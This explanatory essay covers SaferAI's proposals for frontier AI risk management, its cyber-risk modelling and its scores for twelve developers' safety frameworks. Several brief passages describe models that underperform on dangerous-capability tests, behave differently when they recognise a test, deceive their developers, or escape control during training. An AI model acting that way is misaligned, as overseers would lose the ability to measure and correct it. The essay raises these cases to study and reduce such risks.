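# SaferAI's work on risk management standards for frontier AI

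## What SaferAI says is missing from AI developers' safety policies

SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on risk management for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Siméon Campos founded it in 2023. Its central claim is that companies building these models should manage the risk of severe harm much as aviation, nuclear power and finance do: decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, work out how harm could come about, estimate how likely it is, and keep the risk below that limit.

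SaferAI's staff research how to quantify AI risk, starting with cyberattacks, and help to write European and international standards. They also grade companies' safety policies; Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve. SaferAI also advises governments and companies, and according to Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, it co-wrote a safety policy of the kind it grades for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

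SaferAI has several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field but cannot publish a detailed list, according to a grant write-up on Manifund, a charitable funding platform. The grantmaker, Adam Gleave, gave it most of a remaining budget of about $125,000. Gleave thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on standards, but worried that its leaders were inexperienced and had taken on too many kinds of project at once. Campos has since moved on, and lists SaferAI as a previous venture on a forum profile under the name simeon_c.

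### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. The idea came from the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, in 2023. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Practices* called these policies "responsible scaling policies", or RSPs. An RSP states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

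Most of these policies rest on if-then commitments. One of OpenAI's, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces, says roughly that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently", and much of SaferAI's critique concerns that word.

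The if-then form is appealing because, as *The current state of RSPs* points out, people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they do.

A few companies already had safety policies before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish such policies. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, but nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Publication is no longer purely voluntary, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

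### How other industries manage risk

SaferAI judges these policies by a standard that predates them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's own proposal, starts from a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who found five risk management steps common to most industries.

The first step is planning, in which an organisation assigns roles and resources and decides how much risk it will accept. In US aviation, the regulator sets that limit. The Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours. The second step is identification, which means finding what could go wrong and from what source. Analysis then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and ranks them. Treatment means choosing countermeasures and carrying them out. In the last step, control and monitoring, the organisation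 tracks whether the risks and countermeasures behave as expected, and returns to an earlier step when they do not.

Campos emphasizes that the chemical, airline and nuclear industries arrived at the same steps despite having little else in common. This is decent evidence that the steps are general, but weaker evidence that an industry with no accident record can do the third step well.

International standards set out the cycle. ISO 31000 gives guidance on managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that guidance to organisations that develop or use AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets these requirements.

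For the analysis step, the nuclear power and aviation industries use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches into what could happen next, with a probability for each branch. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a set of comments SaferAI sent to OpenAI, describes a scenario simple enough to show the arithmetic. An employee leaks a fully trained model, and a bioterrorist uses it to create a new threat that kills 1% of the population. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a leak in a given year is 1%, the chance of such an attack after a leak is also 1%, and the population is the world's eight billion.

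| Branch | Chance in a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 99% | none |
| Leak, no attack | 0.99% | none |
| Leak, then attack | 0.01% | about 80 million |

Multiplying the last row gives an expected 8,000 deaths a year. Security that made leaks ten times rarer would reduce one factor in that row and cut the total to 800. A fault tree for the same attack would start with the deaths and work back to what they required. The attacker needs the model, the skill and the materials, so those probabilities multiply if they are independent. The model could come from a disloyal employee or an outside hacker, so those two probabilities roughly add.

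The same example shows the weakness. SaferAI proposes using ranges instead of single figures, such as 0.1% to 1%, based on data on leaks at comparable software companies and structured surveys of experts. If both forks have that range, the result is between 80 and 8,000 expected deaths a year. Each further uncertain step widens the range. SaferAI accepts that a first attempt may feel very noisy, but expects the estimates to become more precise with repetition, as it says happened in the nuclear industry.

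### From the 2023 post to the three deficiencies

Campos first criticized responsible scaling policies in a 2023 forum post, weeks after Anthropic published the first one. He called them a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, but said they lacked core components of basic risk management. He also objected that defenders switched between ARC Evals' framework, which could in theory hold ambitious commitments, and the companies' actual policies, which could be weak. When told that these were only first versions, Campos asked for an example of an industry that had raised its own ambition within five years. Aviation had done so over decades, after repeated crashes. Campos also thought the word "responsible" would mislead policymakers, since some experts put the chance of catastrophe from Anthropic's next tier of models at 1%.

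One supporter of these policies, who was helping to get them adopted and had disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, replied that individual companies revise their policies faster than whole industries revise standards. The same supporter thought progress was most likely to come from compromise with people who wanted less caution, and noted that METR had edited its own text in the direction Campos wanted. Another essay from that debate, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, conceded that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation, but argued that even preliminary ones reduce risk because they make protective measures urgent and make a pause more likely if those measures come too slowly.

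The advocate was right about speed. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had reached version 3.0, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both revised theirs. But faster revision can also loosen a policy. Campos pointed out in 2025 that, ten days before releasing its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed a security commitment so that it no longer covered theft by insiders. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed. Campos suspected that the original commitment had also proved harder to keep than expected.

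SaferAI's 2024 comments on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were friendlier and more technical. SaferAI thought OpenAI had improved on Anthropic in several ways. OpenAI planned to test models at every doubling of effective computing power, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. SaferAI cited evidence that a significant new ability had emerged fully within a fivefold increase. OpenAI's board could overturn the chief executive's decisions, and the framework included safety drills, risk forecasts, and a process for finding "unknown unknowns".

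SaferAI made ten suggestions, starting with mapping each capability level to a likelihood and severity of harm. Others asked for outside members on OpenAI's safety advisory group, shared incident reporting, lower thresholds and much stronger security. SaferAI also asked what OpenAI would do if a model crossed a threshold during training. If OpenAI simply went back to the last saved version, adjusted the training and tried again until the model came in under the threshold, it would tend to select for models that do badly on the test without being much less capable. A model just under the threshold in every category might also be more dangerous than one that exceeded a single threshold.

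SaferAI's critique has kept the same form since autumn 2024. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a SaferAI post that accompanied its first company ratings, lists three deficiencies in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Campos and colleagues repeated these criticisms in 2025.

The first missing element is a defined risk tolerance, a level of risk, stated in advance as a probability and a severity over some period, that must not be exceeded. In the post's example, two people dispute whether a company's safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability. One describes a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and thinks that is acceptable, given the risks of inaction. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no test of the model could settle. On this view, every capability threshold already implies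 a risk tolerance, and leaving the number out only prevents outsiders from challenging it. Campos and colleagues add that without a fixed limit, risk can gradually rise from model to model as capabilities outgrow the safeguards.

Second, the policies lack quantitative assessment, or even semi-quantitative assessment such as orders of magnitude or ranges. Developers test what a model can do but seldom publish an estimate of the harm that might result. SaferAI suspects that some developers make such estimates privately but don't publish them because the numbers would look unserious.

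Third, SaferAI finds that companies choose a few categories of risk and test for those, instead of searching for risks systematically. Campos called this cherry-picking, and added that almost no company except Meta publicly describes the scenarios it has in mind. METR's comparison supports the criticism by showing that the categories differ between companies. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. The criticism applies less clearly to OpenAI, which SaferAI had earlier praised for including risk identification.

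Campos and colleagues also complained that the frameworks generally ignore the risk management literature. That criticism may be going out of date. The chapters of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, cover risk identification, analysis and "acceptance determination", in that order, which is the vocabulary SaferAI wanted.

### The developers' case for separate frameworks

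The industry's fullest reply is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says that safety frameworks already draw on nuclear and aviation practice, and does not dispute that AI developers can learn from other industries. It also says that many developers run broad risk management programmes, and that a safety framework is an extra layer for the few risks that conventional methods may not handle, especially risks from capabilities that do not exist yet.

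The Forum's test for which risks belong in a framework bears directly on the charge of cherry-picking. The model must add to the risk beyond what existing tools allow, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and it must be something that could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to reverse. These criteria should produce a short list of risks. SaferAI's objection still partly holds, because the criteria can only be applied to risks that someone has already thought of.

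The Forum's point about numbers is harder to answer. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on how frequently components have failed in the past. Frontier AI has no such record, so its estimates come mostly from expert opinion. Aviation safety deals mainly with unintended failures, whereas AI frameworks focus more on people who intend harm and who, unlike mechanical parts, adapt. The Forum also notes that a general-purpose model has countless uses, while a reactor has one clearly defined use, and that the biological knowledge that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone build a weapon.

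SaferAI answers in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that nuclear risk estimates were poor at first too. Producing them forced experts to publish their methods and let outsiders criticise them, and the estimates improved. This is a persuasive argument for writing scenarios down, but a weaker one for expecting accuracy, since reactor engineers had failures to learn from and nobody can rerun a bioterrorist's decision. The case for stating a risk tolerance does not depend on good estimates, because a company can say what level of risk it would refuse to accept before it can measure that risk well. Outsiders will struggle, though, to hold it to a limit that nobody can check.

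The two sides are closer on this question than the rest of the dispute suggests. The Forum describes two baselines a developer might use to judge its risk. One is a fixed historical standard, which is clear and consistent but could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep using weaker safeguards. The other counts only the risk that a new model adds to what is already available. This baseline adjusts to events but can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release looks harmless compared with the last. Campos and colleagues see almost exactly the same danger in having no fixed limit. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open, and says that deciding which risks are worth their benefits requires inclusive public debate.

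## The 2025 framework and how it turns a risk limit into rules

To keep risk from rising gradually from one release to the next, SaferAI proposes setting the risk limit first and deriving the safeguards from it. Campos and colleagues divide risk management into four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These cover the same activities as the five steps common to other industries. The main change is that governance becomes a separate component, because the frontier AI industry is lightly regulated and has little experience managing risk.

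### Finding the risks

A developer starts with the risks the literature already describes. It may exclude a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must record why. This would prevent the cherry-picking SaferAI objects to.

A list of known risks will miss new ones, so Campos and colleagues add open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. Their example is long context, a model's ability to take in a large amount of text at once. An assessment of biological risk might consider only what a model learned in training. But a model that can read many papers supplied by the user might help with a weapon it learned little about, so the developer would have to redo the assessment. Outside testers should take part, and developers should promise not to suppress their findings.

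The developer then builds risk models, which are step-by-step scenarios leading from a capability to real harm. Each step should be concrete enough for someone to estimate its probability. There are too many scenarios to model them all, so Campos and colleagues tell developers to prioritize the most severe and most probable ones.

### From a tolerance to paired thresholds

Analysis begins with the risk tolerance. When severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues accept a tolerance stated as a described scenario with a numerical probability. One of their examples is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

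An engineer can't check a model against a sentence like that, so the developer translates it into things people can measure. A key risk indicator, or KRI, is a proxy for the level of risk. The most important KRIs measure what the model can do, but some track things outside the company, such as growing use of language models by cybercriminals. A key control indicator, or KCI, is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. It might be a security level, or the number of conversations per month in which users get around a model's restrictions.

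Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold. If the model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the KCI threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they can. Companies' safety frameworks already have this if-then form. SaferAI adds the risk tolerance, which gives a reason for the level of protection required. Once a developer has set any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the third follows.

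As an invented example, suppose one attacker makes one attempt a year, and harm happens only if the attacker gets unrestricted access to the model and then succeeds in using it. The chance of harm in a year is the chance of access multiplied by the chance of success given access. The chance of success depends on the model's capability, which a KRI tracks, and the chance of access depends on the safeguards, which a KCI tracks.

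| What the developer fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Limit of 1% a year, success given access 0.2 | Chance of access must be at most 5% |
| Limit of 1% a year, success given access 0.4 | Chance of access must be at most 2.5% |
| Limit of 1% a year, chance of access 5% | Success given access must be at most 0.2 |
| Success given access 0.4, chance of access 5% | Risk is 2% a year, twice the limit |

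If a model doubles an attacker's chance of success once they have access, its safeguards must therefore halve the chance that the attacker gets access. With ten independent attackers instead of one, each still with a 20% chance of success given access, each attacker's chance of access would have to fall to about 0.5%.

Campos and colleagues think the third row is closest to the real situation because few safeguards work against the most serious risks. A developer therefore mostly has to take its safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities. They also describe the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants a model to be very good at coding could allot more of its permitted risk to cyberattack scenarios, leaving less for other scenarios.

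The framework includes an example, labeled as fictional, that uses Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3, on a scale of how hard it is for outsiders to steal the model. This rule is meant to keep the annual chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

### What happened to the 60% threshold

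When SaferAI published the example in February 2025, models scored far below 60%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, at about 20%. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 55% to 60%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners, had solved all 35 challenges in a subset of the test on each of ten attempts. Anthropic now considers the test too easy to be informative about frontier models.

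The fictional rule's 60% threshold would still work, because a model that scores 100% has passed it. But developers could not use Cybench to decide when to move from security level 3 to level 4, because a model that only just manages the hardest task gets the same score as one that finds it easy. Murray and colleagues had chosen Cybench for their own risk models partly because AI had not yet reached the top score, but AI reached it within months.

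A threshold would last longer if it described what an attacker could achieve, and developers replaced the tests when they became too easy for models. Campos and colleagues go some way towards this. They suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then form the benchmark, so the score would be based on a real-world effect. Someone would still have to write harder tasks for the next threshold.

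### What the limit measures and who should set it

Campos and colleagues say that a tolerance should eventually be a product of probability and severity, but their examples take a different form. A limit on the product is a limit on expected loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $500 million the same as a 50% chance of losing $10 million, since both come to $5 million. The Cybench example instead caps the chance of exceeding a given level of harm, so the likely $10 million loss doesn't count because it falls below that level.

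The cap is also the same however far the damage exceeds the threshold. A 0.9% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 0.9% chance of a $1 trillion loss would both comply, although the expected losses are $9 million and $9 billion. For catastrophes, a cap is probably still more useful than a limit on expected loss, because an average can make a rare disaster look like a modest annual cost. But a developer would need several caps, with lower permitted probabilities for worse outcomes.

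Aviation also caps a defined disaster. It allows at most one catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, per billion flight hours. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years of nonstop flight to reach that many hours. This limit is hard to compare directly with SaferAI's examples because an hourly rate permits more accidents as air traffic grows, while SaferAI's annual caps stay the same however many people use a model.

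Campos and colleagues are more interested in the fact that a regulator chose the number, rather than Boeing or Airbus. They think regulators should also set the risk tolerance for AI, through a democratically legitimate process. Until that happens, they think developers should publish their own limits, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

A regulator would also be useful because risks add up across developers. If ten developers each keep their own independent risk of a disaster to 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is nearly 10%. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, but their budget divides risk only within a company. Someone with authority over all the companies would have to divide the total among them.

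### Treatment, governance and timing

Risk treatment means using safeguards to meet the KCI thresholds. Containment measures control who can access the model, for example through isolated storage or programmes to catch disloyal staff. They also include confining a model that acts autonomously. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, for example through filters on requests and answers, safety training, and checks on customers' identities.

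Assurance processes become necessary when a model is clearly capable of causing harm. The developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it fails tests of dangerous capabilities, and needs positive evidence that it won't cause the harm it is capable of. Campos and colleagues mention using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to detect deception reliably. They also say that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for large language models, so developers would need credible plans for creating one, with the assumptions stated. This is a weak point in the framework because a plan doesn't yet provide any protection, and the rule to stop when controls fall short ought to apply here too.

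Governance settles who decides and who checks. Campos and colleagues set out six functions:

- **Decision-making:** named senior managers own particular risks and follow set rules for going ahead or stopping.
- **Advice and challenge:** a chief risk officer questions those managers but doesn't make the decisions.
- **Culture:** staff can report problems without fear of retaliation.
- **Oversight:** a board committee watches senior management.
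- **Audit:** independent internal and external auditors test whether the system works.
- **Transparency:** the company discloses its risks, governance structure and incidents.

Most of the work should happen before the final training run, the large run that produces the finished model. Strong security takes a long time to build, and early analysis avoids the weeks before a launch, when commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. An aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts flying, but Campos and colleagues think a model could escape human control while still in training.

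Early planning depends on predicting what the model will be able to do. For this, Campos and colleagues rely on scaling laws, the observed relationships between training resources and model performance. The developer predicts which thresholds the model will cross and prepares the safeguards, leaving only measurement and open-ended red teaming for later.

Recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI's hacking ability would improve. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. A developer that had planned its security around the earlier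 estimate would have been late. The repeated testing that Campos and colleagues require during training would reveal the error, but not in time to build protections that take years.

### Justifying the numbers

The framework depends on the claim that a given score, combined with a given safeguard, keeps risk below the limit. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance, and that the field still lacks a detailed understanding of how harm would occur.

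Writing down a guess about an attacker's chance of access doesn't make it more accurate, so SaferAI's point that companies' thresholds already imply a risk tolerance does little to support the pairing. Its argument that nuclear risk estimates improved with practice is more relevant, and SaferAI has since started making estimates for cyberattacks.

The work began with a pilot study of a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group was to succeed if it had a language model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. Forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts thought the models of the time raised it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve every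 task in the benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

Only seven experts completed the two-hour exercise, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups. One reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought hacking puzzles were too tidy to predict success in real operations. Murray and colleagues recognised that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. The range of 40–65% is wide for a single step. The model in the exercise was hypothetical, but a real one, Claude Mythos Preview, now exists.

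*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) set out the full method. The researchers calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm. They first estimate each quantity without AI. Experts then estimate how a model with a given benchmark score would change it, giving a range as well as a best guess. A computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total risk.

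Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are useful partly because they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, someone can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected annual damage above the level without AI, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The estimated risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, and the researchers attribute part of that fall to how they produced the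 estimates.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine took part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, so running the exercise for all nine scenarios was impractical. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

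Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences, and in places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times larger. With a limit of 1%, estimates of 0.3% and 3% lead to opposite decisions. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

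The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get round most safeguards. That may be realistic, but it means the models link capability to harm without linking safeguards to harm. In the invented example, they would help to estimate the 0.2 but not the 5%. They also estimate expected annual damage, while the 2025 framework's example caps the chance of a large loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the latter, and that experts find rare, extreme losses hard to estimate.

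*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which several SaferAI staff co-wrote, gives the most thorough list of remaining problems. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who broadly regarded benchmarks as insufficient for risk modelling. They were also concerned that models were becoming too capable for the tests, and that a model might behave differently when it recognises one.

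Their most damaging point for the 2025 framework is that risk models include only some of the ways harm could happen, so their total may be only a lower bound. A developer needs an upper bound to show that risk is below a limit. If the modelled scenarios add up to 0.6% a year and the limit is 1%, the developer still doesn't know whether it has complied, because the scenarios nobody modelled could easily add more than 0.4%. A lower bound is still useful for deciding which safeguard to build first.

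No one can check the models against past catastrophes either, since the ones they describe haven't happened. Even for cybercrime, the best-documented of the risks, estimates of the damage vary widely, and sources rarely record whether AI played a part. This weakens the argument that wrong predictions will become obvious. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do, and having independent evaluators challenge the developers' models.

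They also suggest testing the models piece by piece. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task such as hacking. The result can replace or correct an expert's guess about one step. But Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking an espionage target, and that a trial can only measure AI systems that already exist. The steps researchers can check this way are mostly those involving less skilled attackers and current AI systems.

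## How SaferAI scored twelve developers' safety frameworks

SaferAI also used the 2025 framework to grade the safety policies developers had already published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) covers the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments. The study came out in December 2025, and SaferAI revised it in 2026. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

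These figures leave out companies without a published framework. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still hadn't published one, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which weren't signatories.

### How one score is built

The marking scheme has 65 criteria in four groups, one for each component of the 2025 framework, and each group counts for a quarter of the total. A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if its policy never mentions the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider".

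SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria each, for a total of 780 scores. For each score, it published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, which together came to more than 100,000 words.

Anthropic's score for risk identification shows the arithmetic:

| Part of risk identification | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 37.5% | 15.0 |
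| Unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 28.5% | 11.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 26.4 |

Anthropic's 37.5% is the average of 50% for covering the risks in the literature and 25% for explaining which ones it left out. It scored 26% for risk identification after rounding, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for governance, for an average of 34%.

SaferAI chose the weights, some of which are surprising. Setting a risk tolerance counts for just under 9% of the total, even though the lack of a defined one was the first of SaferAI's three complaints about these policies. A policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short counts for about 3%, barely more than the 2.5% for having an oversight body outside the board of directors.

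### The results and the peer ceiling

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
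| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best of the twelve developers' provisions on every criterion. It is 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that much stronger commitments are feasible, since at least one of the twelve has already made each of them.

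Other parts of the paper give the ceiling as 51% or 52%, mainly because they give a lower ceiling for risk analysis, 28% or 30% instead of 39%. The 39% follows from SaferAI's own weights. Within risk analysis, the best available scores are 23% for setting a risk tolerance, which has a weight of 35%, and 48% for putting one into practice, which has a weight of 65%.

The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve subjective scores on each of 65 criteria also picks out the scorers' most lenient judgements. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI earned 24 of the 65 top scores. Those five may have something to learn from the others, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that another explanation is possible, since ambitious promises are easier to publish when there is less pressure to carry them out.

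Governance has the widest gap between the ceiling (75%) and the median (20%). Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long known how to run risk committees and audits, and most of the necessary practices already exist somewhere in the AI industry. OpenAI has a safety advisory group that reviews evidence and makes recommendations to management. G42 has a management committee for AI risk. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Each of these measures earned 90%, but no company has all three.

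Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling. Companies can't simply adopt banks' practices here, because the methods they need may not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can improve governance by adopting existing practices but need to invent new ones for risk analysis. The distinction is useful, though slightly weakened by the fact that companies could also more than double the median risk analysis score by copying one another.

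### What the companies promise

Most companies describe in words the outcomes they want to prevent. Meta earned 75% for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI earned 50% for specifying the harm as over 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. No company says what probability of such an outcome it would accept, so none has a risk tolerance as SaferAI defines it.

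The safeguards are just as hard to check. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for its protections against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining why a given capability needs a given level of security.

No developer scored above 10% on unknown risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", and Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming could turn up new ones, but no company describes a process for finding risks outside its existing list before it releases a model. The 2025 framework also asks developers to commit to not interfering with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve scored zero on this.

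Four companies tied for the best score on pausing, at 50%. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds, but doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI's rule is that discretionary language scores lower, so it is hard to see why xAI got the same score as OpenAI.

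Seven companies got zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework is subject to "independent internal audit", though it isn't clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. Outside audits are more common. G42 promises one every year, and Anthropic promises one about every year but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

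The developers' commitments to assurance processes for models that might act against their wishes are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got the highest score, 25%, for planning to develop such processes, but none has said when the processes would be ready.

### Ratings from 2024 to 2026

SaferAI published its first company ratings in October 2024. It scored companies from 0 to 5, and none scored above 4, the threshold for a strong rating. SaferAI left out internal governance because it thought governance influenced everything else it was measuring and might therefore be counted twice.

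The July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, included governance and gave scores as percentages. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the previous round.

SaferAI changed its method between the 2024 and 2025 rounds, though Semafor described them as the same analysis. In 2024 SaferAI gave credit for anything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. It now grades only the safety framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once, and that the old method favoured companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons, but the change means that a company's rise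 or fall between 2024 and 2025 may have little to do with its behaviour.

Since July 2025, the ratings have relied on the same kind of document, and the overall scores have barely changed. In the revised study, Anthropic, Meta and xAI score one or two points lower, and the other two companies' scores are unchanged. Some component scores changed more. *Risk Identification* (2025), a table published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a California nonprofit, uses SaferAI's criteria and gives Meta 33%, while the revised study gives it 23%. SaferAI lists only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during its analysis, so Meta's ten-point drop is probably due to rescoring or reworded criteria.

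xAI's case is harder to untangle. On setting a risk tolerance, it has 57% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and 13% in the revised study. In between, xAI replaced its draft policy, and SaferAI changed the criteria from requiring a tolerance for "most" risks to requiring one for all of them. Either change could have lowered the score.

### Commitments that became weaker

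Comparing versions of the same policy avoids most of these problems, because anyone can check both texts. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The February draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

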